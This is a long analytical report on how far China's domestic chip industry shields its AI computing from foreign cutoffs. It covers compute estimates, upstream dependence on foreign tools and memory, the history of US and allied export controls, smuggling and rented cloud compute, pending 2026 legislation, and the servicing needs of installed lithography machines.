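# Does a domestic chip industry protect China's AI computing from foreign cutoffs?

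## What China's AI computing depends on and what would count as secure

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of this computing power, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese customers get about 1.03 million of that by renting machines in other countries. Chinese-made chips supply 904,000, legally imported foreign chips 460,000, and chips smuggled in despite American export rules 452,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000.

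An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing equal, on paper, to one H100, a chip that the American firm Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950DT, from China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, the links between chips, or software. Nvidia built its H20 chip for China with weak arithmetic and fast memory. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to training than to inference.

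A cutoff happens when a foreign government or supplier cuts off something that China's AI computing uses. That could be chips, rented machines, or something further up the supply chain, such as the equipment in a Chinese chip factory. China has responded by building its own chip industry, and by one measure it has nearly finished. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projects that domestic suppliers will take almost 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. How much this protects China's AI computing depends on what goes into a Chinese chip.

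### From design software to a working cluster

Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. According to the market researcher TrendForce, two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, held 31% and 30% of the world market in 2024, and Germany's Siemens held 13%. TrendForce estimates that China met a little over a tenth of its own needs. Industry sources in Yicai's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* gave foreign vendors about 70% of the Chinese market in 2025, which would leave local firms a larger share than TrendForce's estimate. By either estimate, most of the software is foreign. Huawei has since linked tools from several Chinese developers into one working chain and tried it on a real chip project, as TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) describes.

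The finished design goes to a factory, which builds many copies of it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cuts the wafer into dies. Factories state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin to process. TSMC of Taiwan is the world's leading contract manufacturer, and SMIC is China's. They differ mainly in process node, a generation of chipmaking named in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors per square millimetre, though the name no longer matches any length on the chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

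Most of that gap is due to lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image enough to print lines about 38 nanometres wide in one exposure. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 13 nanometres wide. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never licensed one for export to China.

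SMIC works around this with multipatterning, which prints a single layer in two or more exposures, shifted so that the lines of one fall between the lines of another. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips this way, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. American Affairs describes SMIC pushing its ASML machines past their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

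Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls quickly with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% good dies for phone chips of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for dies of 800 square millimetres at the same defect density. AI chips need large dies, so a mediocre process lowers their yield far more than that of phone chips.

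After each exposure, etching tools carve the printed pattern into the wafer, deposition tools coat it with thin films, and polishing tools flatten it again. These steps are repeated dozens of times per chip. Chinese firms are doing much better at making these tools. One of them, AMEC, had more than 8,800 process chambers at work on over 220 production lines by June, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). The table lists shares of world sales from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and shares inside China from Bits&Chips' *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

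| Machines | Share of world sales, 2024 (CSET) | Chinese-made share inside China (Bits&Chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 18% |
| Etching | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% (dry etching only) | over 40% |
| Deposition | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | over 40% |
| Polishing | US 60% | no figure |

The 18% for lithography is far above Chinese toolmakers' world share, which is close to zero, partly because they sell mostly at home. Another reason, presumably, is that the figure includes simple machines for older kinds of chip, since the main Chinese maker, SMEE, has just 4% of world sales even in one of those older classes. The figure does not mean 18% of the machines that can print an AI chip.

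Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese machines made up 35% of tools installed at the country's factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. This probably covers only machines installed during the year. A Korean account, 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, treats the 35% as a share of all machines in the factories. That is hard to believe, because even if half of all new machines were Chinese, the total stock would have to grow by two-thirds in one year to raise the share from 25% to 35%. By value the Chinese share is lower, about 23%, because the expensive machines are still foreign.

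An average of this kind can't show whether a factory would keep running after a cutoff, because a wafer has to pass through every step. A production line with Chinese machines at nine of its ten steps still stops if it loses the Dutch machine at the tenth. Materials pose the same problem. Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop photoresist for advanced DUV lithography, earned only a little over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from it in 2024, according to China Services Info's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*.

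The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor and connects to it through thousands of tiny wires. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, lead this market with Micron of the United States (박, 2026, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동*). *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (CEIAS, 2026) estimates that China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is three to four years behind them. Huawei has already had to design around the shortage. Epoch AI thinks that one version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses something closer to phone memory instead of HBM and reaches 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the HBM version. During inference, the lower speed is tolerable while a model reads a prompt but a handicap while it writes its answer.

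Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base called the interposer. The finished package is what people usually mean by an AI chip. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview from a Berlin-based China institute, ranks China as a leader in assembling, testing and packaging chips. Advanced packaging is harder for China, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process for AI chips, among the technologies to which the country's access remains "severely constrained". Chinese packaging firms also buy much of their equipment abroad. The bonding machines that Huawei needs for its plan to stack processor dies come mainly from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Export rules do not yet cover these machines.

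Finally, China's AI computing depends on linking chips into clusters. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so the network and the software matter as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia links 72 chips into a unit with very fast connections, while Huawei links 384 weaker chips across 16 racks. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

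### Upstream dependence

A country that makes its own chips instead of importing them has to import other things to make them. Upstream dependence is this reliance on foreign machines, parts, materials and software. A domestic chip industry can replace reliance on foreign chips with upstream dependence, which leaves the country still reliant on foreign suppliers.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is the clearest example of Chinese-made computing that depends on foreign parts. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made computing includes 650,000 of these chips, equivalent to about 499,000 H100s, or 55% of the total. But Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Other units may have had different parts, but much of the computing counted as Chinese-made consisted of foreign silicon in a Chinese package. Huawei's newer chips rely much more on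 SMIC for their dies and increasingly on CXMT for memory, so the dependence shifts to the foreign machines in those firms' factories. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record in 2025, as Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) shows, although many of those machines went to factories that make older kinds of chips.

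Making chips domestically instead of importing them still helps China, mainly by delaying the effects of a foreign cutoff. When imported chips stop arriving, China immediately loses the computing they would have provided, but a lithography machine delivered in 2023 keeps printing wafers whatever its maker's government later decides. The drawback is that a chip factory needs dozens of willing suppliers, several of which have no substitute, while a chip buyer needs only one.

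### What stops, and how soon

Some cutoffs take effect faster than others. If a government bans new sales of chips to China, Chinese data centres keep the chips they already have but get no more from that source.

A ban on servicing works more slowly and less predictably. Chinese factories already run many foreign machines, which need maintenance, spare parts, calibration and software from their makers. Without this support, the factories would keep producing for a while, but output and yield would decline at a rate that outsiders can only estimate.

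Chips already installed can keep running without US or Dutch approval, but they eventually fail. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out. Nvidia does not service clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

The computing that China rents from foreign cloud companies could disappear fastest, because those companies keep the machines and can close an account within hours. ChinaTalk estimates that it makes up more than a third of all the computing China uses. Chinese factories could replace it only as fast as they make new chips.

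### Three questions that need separate answers

People who disagree about whether China's supply is secure are often answering different questions. Some are asking how likely a cutoff is, which depends on politics and on how each side could retaliate. Others are asking how much computing would survive a cutoff, which takes engineering and a lot of counting to estimate. Still others are asking whether the surviving amount would be enough for a stated purpose by a stated date. The same stock of chips might be enough to run a public chatbot next year but far too small to train a frontier model in 2028.

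Most of the familiar statistics don't help answer any of these questions. A 90% share of the home market shows only who sells the chips. Huawei's output as a fraction of Nvidia's, under 4% this year, compares it with a rival, which matters for security only if the goal is to keep up with that rival. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that without agreed measures of success, debate over export controls becomes "legibility theater", in which analysts count what is easy to count.

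A hypothetical example shows how one country's supply of computing can be safer but smaller than another's. Country A imports 100 units of computing a year and makes none. Country B imports 40 and makes 30. If there is a one-in-five chance that imports stop, A can expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 units and B can expect 0.8 × 40 + 30 = 62. But if imports do stop, A gets nothing and B still gets 30. B gives up 18 units on average for that minimum of 30, and it would average more than A only if the chance of a cutoff were above one in two.

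Which country is more secure depends on what it needs the units for.

| Units needed in the year | A's chance of having them | B's chance of having them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 100% |
| 60 | 80% | 80% |
| 90 | 80% | 0% |

The trade-off exists only because B imports less than A. If B made its 30 units and still imported 100, it would be better off in every case. So it matters whether home production adds to imports or replaces them, and China has at times chosen to replace them. Epoch AI notes that after Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip.

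B's floor falls over time if the foreign government also cuts off parts that B's factories need. Suppose the factories' output drops by a third each year, from 30 units in the first year to 20 in the second and about 13 in the third. B can then meet a need for 25 units a year only in the first year, although the table made it look certain to meet that need every year.

Counting installed chips, however, favours A. If both countries had three normal years before the cutoff, A has 300 units running when it comes and B has 210. If no chips fail, B needs three years of undisturbed production at 30 units a year to catch up. If its factories' output falls by a third each year, all their future production adds up to 90 units, so B approaches A's total but never reaches it.

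## Listing the foreign supplies that can be cut and how each has been cut before

The United States and its allies have cut off several supplies that China's AI computing depends on, and reversed some of these cutoffs within weeks. These cases are the best guide to how much warning China would get before another cutoff and how much would still get through.

Most of the decisions came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. BIS seldom bans a sale outright, but instead requires a licence and announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance. BIS can publish a rule for everyone or write to a single company, requiring licences from the day the letter arrives. The United States also claims authority over many products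 that foreign companies make with American technology. This gives it leverage over almost every advanced chip factory in the world, since they all use American machines.

### Finished chips

In late August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed licences, effective immediately, to export its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. General rules followed on 7 October, covering chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions for China with slower links, the A800 and H800. Chinese companies bought these legally for about a year, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

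The October 2023 rules closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test. They rely mainly on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the general limit was 4,800. BIS had planned to give a month's notice, but six days after announcing the rules it told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately.

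Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores only about 2,400. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for that chip too, again by letter and without notice, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The US government reversed itself in July. But Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025.

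The next reversal concerned a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It moved chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one just under the limit.

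TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier license review covers only chips exported from the United States after independent laboratory testing there, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A chip sent straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Sellers must therefore bring the chips into the United States first, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff when they arrive. Sellers must also certify that there is enough supply for American buyers and that safeguards exist against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

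Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had no plans for further shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Chinese sales were only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, so the company can afford to wait.

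Beijing has probably done more than Washington to keep the H200 out. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS eased its policy, cites a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials had reportedly said in July that approvals might total fewer than 200,000, for training only, and that companies should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run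 them.

If each chip in Hong Kong counts as one H100-equivalent, they would total 600,000, more than the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China's legally imported chips. But the Hong Kong count comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed price of $27,000 per H200, the $2.4 billion in those accounts would buy about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in earlier quarters or not yet recorded them, or the count may be too high.

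If Chinese companies already own the chips, the stockpile is also a kind of reserve, because Beijing could let the chips into China even after Washington stopped all new sales.

American permission to sell the H20 and the H200 to China did not ensure their supply. A sale needs a licence from Washington, Nvidia's willingness to sell and approval from Beijing, and in December 2026 only the licence is readily available. Weaker chips are a partial exception. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. It is unclear how many will arrive. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the current quarter.

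### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips make up about 16% of China's computing if ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is used. Substituting Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 raises the share to about 22%. All of these chips entered China after the government had formally cut off the supply, so the estimates measure how much computing got past the rules on finished chips.

Prices give a rough indication of whether enforcement is getting tighter. One person quoted by AsiaOne said that by the end of October an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $860,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Tighter enforcement would raise prices, but so would growing demand for AI, and demand in China has grown a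 lot.

The best-known case is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia did so because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let it examine some of the equipment during inspections of the data centres. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public when he said earlier that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion.

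The testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens but provides little evidence of its scale. Nvidia's former chief has reasons to understate the amount, the senators questioning him had reasons to exaggerate it, and neither side offered a count that could replace the estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI.

Nvidia has since built software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. If this works, the supply of smuggled chips will shrink gradually.

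### Computing rented abroad

The largest foreign supply, at 1.03 million H100-equivalents, is also the one governments have restricted least. American rules on AI chips cover hardware exports. Renting a Chinese developer time on a chip in Malaysia exports no hardware, so the chip's owner generally needs no licence. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, opened the hearing by complaining that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

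BIS has taken some steps to limit remote use of chips, such as the safeguards it requires for H200 licences. American officials have also proposed rules for cloud companies. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the export controls have no built-in way to check who uses a chip after it is sold. A ban on renting would therefore depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

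No government has yet cut off China's rented computing on a large scale, so there is no direct evidence of how fast China would lose it. The nearest precedent is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered an American AI developer to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes businesses and government users in allied countries losing access without warning.

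A cloud company might behave in the same way if it were unsure which of its customers were Chinese. It could probably identify them more easily than a chatbot company could, because a chatbot has millions of users, while a company renting thousands of chips has a contract and a bill in its name. Chinese customers whose identity was hidden would still get some computing. Restoring access would be quick unless the machines had since been rented to someone else.

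### Foundry service

Chinese companies can also design chips and pay a foreign factory, or foundry, to make them. Huawei relied on TSMC for this until 2020. On 15 May that year BIS extended its authority to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, but the rule allowed 120 days for wafers already in production, and the last shipments left by mid-September. Huawei stockpiled chips during those months. It didn't release a phone with a comparable processor made domestically by SMIC until August 2023.

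The rule named Huawei, so other Chinese designers could keep using TSMC. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC had made dies matching that design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS then wrote to TSMC, which stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers from 11 November. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies. It also issued a rule requiring foundries to treat an advanced chip as restricted unless they had good evidence that it wasn't.

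CSIS, citing government officials, reported that more than 2 million dies reached Huawei. Each 910C uses two processor dies, so 2 million dies could make 1 million chips before packaging losses. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 910Cs in China, which needed 1.3 million dies. This single leak could therefore have supplied the dies for every 910C in that count, and those chips provide more than half of the computing that ChinaTalk classes as Chinese-made.

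The 910C shows how much a company can obtain before anyone notices, but it doesn't prove what China can make after a cutoff. Huawei can keep the TSMC dies it has but can't order more, so they count towards the stock of computing and shouldn't be used to project future output.

### Memory and design software

The United States did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until two years after its first chip rules. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of every type of HBM then in production, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply. But news of the plan had been circulating since the summer, and Chinese companies stocked up in the second half of the year.

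HBM attached to a finished chip is covered by the rules for that chip. An H200 carries six stacks, so the decision to allow the H200 also allowed some HBM into China, though only for use with Nvidia's processors. Huawei still needs separate stacks for its own chips, and its efforts to design around HBM suggest that the control on separate stacks still constrains it.

Design software has the shortest history of cutoffs. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement at the start of July as part of a trade truce. The restriction lasted about five weeks, too short to delay many designs, but it gave Huawei and other Chinese companies a strong reason to work on their own tools. It is the clearest case of the United States using a cutoff as leverage, and there is no sign that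 Washington meant it to last.

### Chipmaking machines

China has never received an EUV lithography machine. ASML had an order from a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, but in 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, withheld permission to ship it. The Dutch government still does not allow the export.

Restrictions on less advanced machines came later and in stages. The American rules that BIS issued in October 2022 immediately restricted equipment for advanced factories. Five days later they also barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. US toolmakers quickly pulled staff out of Chinese plants, which was the first real cutoff of servicing.

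Japan and the Netherlands moved more slowly. Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment in March 2023 and began enforcing them in July. The Dutch government also announced its plan in March and required licences for ASML's better immersion DUV machines from September. Existing licences let ASML keep shipping until the end of the year, but the government withdrew some of them shortly before then. In October 2023 the United States used its authority over American parts to restrict sales of two older ASML immersion machines to advanced factories. The Dutch government took over licensing those machines in September 2024.

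Chinese factories used the delays to buy machines. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales. Some of this was ordinary demand for older kinds of chip, and ASML was also working through a backlog of Chinese orders. But the pattern is consistent with buyers expecting to lose access soon.

ASML now needs a licence to sell any immersion machine to China. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about a fifth. The rules have an important loophole because they treat factories differently according to what they make, even though the same immersion machine can print both older and advanced chips.

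### The three bills of December 2026

Three bills before the US Congress would restrict several of these supplies at once. Lawmakers have attached all three to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version already included one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 8 December the Senate and House released new drafts (for the House's, see US House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The two drafts have identical wording on export controls, according to Stan's *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (2026).

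The MATCH Act would give allied countries 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which Washington would apply its own rules to their companies' products. Anyone servicing equipment at a Chinese chip factory would need a licence. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that an earlier version would have banned the servicing of restricted machines altogether. Factories in China owned by non-Chinese companies would be exempt, including the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there. The rules would expire after five years.

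How much this would cut is still uncertain. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that even the softened text would stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy now (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The effect on servicing depends on how BIS would judge licence applications. A presumption of denial would come close to a ban, while case-by-case review might change little at first.

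The AI Overwatch Act would order the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most powerful finished chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for 18 months. Since Blackwell chips are already barred from China, the act would mainly stop the president from letting them in. The H200 would remain eligible for a licence, but Congress would have 30 days to block such sales. McGuire also said the legislation would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would bring China's rented computing under American export controls for the first time.

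The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department a year to start requiring proof that chips sold abroad have stayed where they are supposed to be, for example through audits or location checks.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the allies' 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, the rules on tracking chips would be due at the end of 2027, and the ban on Blackwell sales would last until about the end of June 2028.

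The 150 days would also give Chinese factories time to stockpile machines. The extra stock is roughly the length of the notice multiplied by the increase in purchases. A factory that doubles its purchases for five months starts the cutoff with five extra months' worth of machines. One that manages only a 40% increase, because ASML's production is already sold out, gets two months' worth. Factories have in effect had notice since at least July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to put the bills into the defence act.

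None of this is law yet. On 8 December, before the drafts came out later that day, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The drafts included it anyway, so it would now be delayed only if lawmakers removed it or failed to pass the defence bill this year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to argue against the act. A vote was possible that week.

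### Why "a cutoff" is several events

So far, no cutoff has stopped every foreign supply to Chinese AI at once. Washington has restricted finished chips while allowing sales of chipmaking machines, and restricted memory while allowing rented computing. In 2025 it cut off design software and the H20 chip within weeks of each other, then restored both in July. Any estimate of what China would have left after a cutoff needs to state which supplies stop, when, after how much notice, and for how long.

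How easily a cutoff can be reversed also depends on who imposed it and in what form. BIS can reverse a letter in an afternoon. A law like the AI Overwatch Act limits what the president can do until it expires or Congress changes it, and a rule that depends on the Netherlands or Japan can weaken if either government changes its mind. Even a full reversal doesn't always restore supply, as Beijing showed with the H20.

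The supplies overlap. An H200 contains HBM, and a die from TSMC can end up in a chip that analysts count as Chinese. Adding up the losses from each cutoff can therefore count the same computing twice.

The table lists the supplies roughly in order of how soon losing them would affect China. The timings for rented computing and servicing are the least certain because there is little evidence on them.

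| Supply | Notice given in the past | When China feels the loss | How easily it comes back | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | No large cutoff yet | Within hours or days | Quickly, if the machines are still free | Mostly unrestricted; defence bill would require licences |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | None to two weeks | At the next delivery | Quickly in law, but Beijing must agree | H200 licences available; Nvidia not shipping |
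| Design software | None | At the next update or new licence | Restored after five weeks in 2025 | On sale |
| Smuggled chips | Not applicable | Gradually, as enforcement improves | Depends on enforcement | Still arriving |
| Foundry service | 120 days in 2020; days in 2024 | When stored dies run out | Not restored to Huawei since 2020 | Closed for advanced AI chips |
| Separate HBM stacks | Four weeks, after months of rumours | When stored stacks run out | Quickly in law; no easing so far | Restricted |
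| Servicing | Five days in 2022 | Over months or years | Engineers can return, but lost output is gone | Defence bill would require licences |
| New machines | None from the US; about four to six months from Japan and the Netherlands | When a factory next needs to expand | Slowly, because machines take months to build and install | EUV refused; immersion DUV needs a licence |

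## Estimating how long installed lithography machines would keep working

SMIC prints the dies for Huawei's newest AI chips on immersion machines that ASML has already delivered. If ASML stopped servicing them, Chinese factories would have to do it themselves or find someone else who could.

### What servicing consists of

An immersion machine uses laser light to print the same pattern about a hundred times across each wafer. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that it can process more than 300 wafers an hour, which leaves less than 12 seconds for each. The stage carrying the wafer has to move fast while staying within a few nanometres of the right position, and the film of water under the lens has to stay free of bubbles.

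ASML's engineers recalibrate the machines, replace worn parts, trace faults and update the software when a factory changes its process. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. Chinese factories handle daily upkeep, but *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网, says they still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules, diagnose difficult faults and repair parts. The MATCH Act would restrict servicing, which it defines to include remote support, software, training and help with tuning a process as well as engineers' visits.

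At the end of 2023, ASML had more than 1,600 employees, 12 warehouses and a repair centre in China. Feng's *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions* describes plans for another centre. Worldwide, ASML meets over 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, according to its *Customer Support*. A factory with next-day delivery has little reason to keep many spare parts, at least until it expects to lose the service.

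ASML doesn't publish failure rates for each part, but the laser probably wears out first. It makes light by sending electric discharges through a gas, and each discharge erodes the electrodes. Manufacturers rate the chamber that holds the electrodes for tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires 6,000 times a second for a third of the year produces about 63 billion pulses, so a laser in a busy factory may need a new chamber every year. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes many of these lasers in California, so the US government could restrict the parts even if the Dutch government disagrees.

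The seals and nozzles that control the water also wear, and so does the surface that holds the wafer. Motors and position sensors should last longer, although the machine stops if one fails. The lenses probably last longest, but only the German company Zeiss makes them for ASML, and a factory can't easily replace one itself. Software doesn't wear out, but engineers may need ASML's diagnostic programs to get a replacement part working properly.

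### Why multipatterning would suffer first

A machine that has drifted slightly out of adjustment can still print older types of chip. Advanced chips require more precise alignment because multipatterning needs separate exposures to line up. On the NXT:1980i, ASML's most common immersion model in China, patterns from two different machines should line up to within 2.5 nanometres, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026).

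Suppose a factory uses two exposures to print lines 19 nanometres wide with 19-nanometre gaps, half the smallest width the machine can print in one exposure. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nanometres, the gaps on either side of each new line become 16.5 and 21.5 nanometres. If poor maintenance doubles the error to 5 nanometres, the gaps become 14 and 24 nanometres, and the narrower one may cause a short circuit. The same error would matter much less on a chip with 38-nanometre gaps.

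Each additional exposure is also another chance for an error. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each with immersion machines. If 0.5% of exposures on those layers were misaligned, 94% of wafers would get through 12 exposures (one per layer) without an error, and 79% would get through 48 (four per layer). At a 1% error rate, those shares would fall to 89% and 62%.

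The loss of finished chips would be smaller than this, because factories check alignment before etching. If a layer is misaligned, they can strip off the photoresist and print the layer again, which takes more machine time but saves the wafer. They can also use a self-aligned method, in which a thin film on the sides of the first lines sets the position of the rest. This method still needs further exposures to cut the lines to length, and those have to be aligned too.

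### How many machines there are

People often say that China has about 1,400 ASML machines. The figure comes from Shen's November 2023 interview with TMTPost, in which he said ASML would have installed "nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines" in China by the end of that year. Metrology machines measure wafers and don't print anything. The total also appears to count machines from as far back as ASML's first delivery to China in 1988, so it would include lithography machines far too old to make AI chips.

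The same interview also led to a mistaken report that China would have 600 DUV machines by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* first made this claim, but later corrected the translation. Shen was referring to the number of DUV machines ASML hoped to be able to build each year for the whole world.

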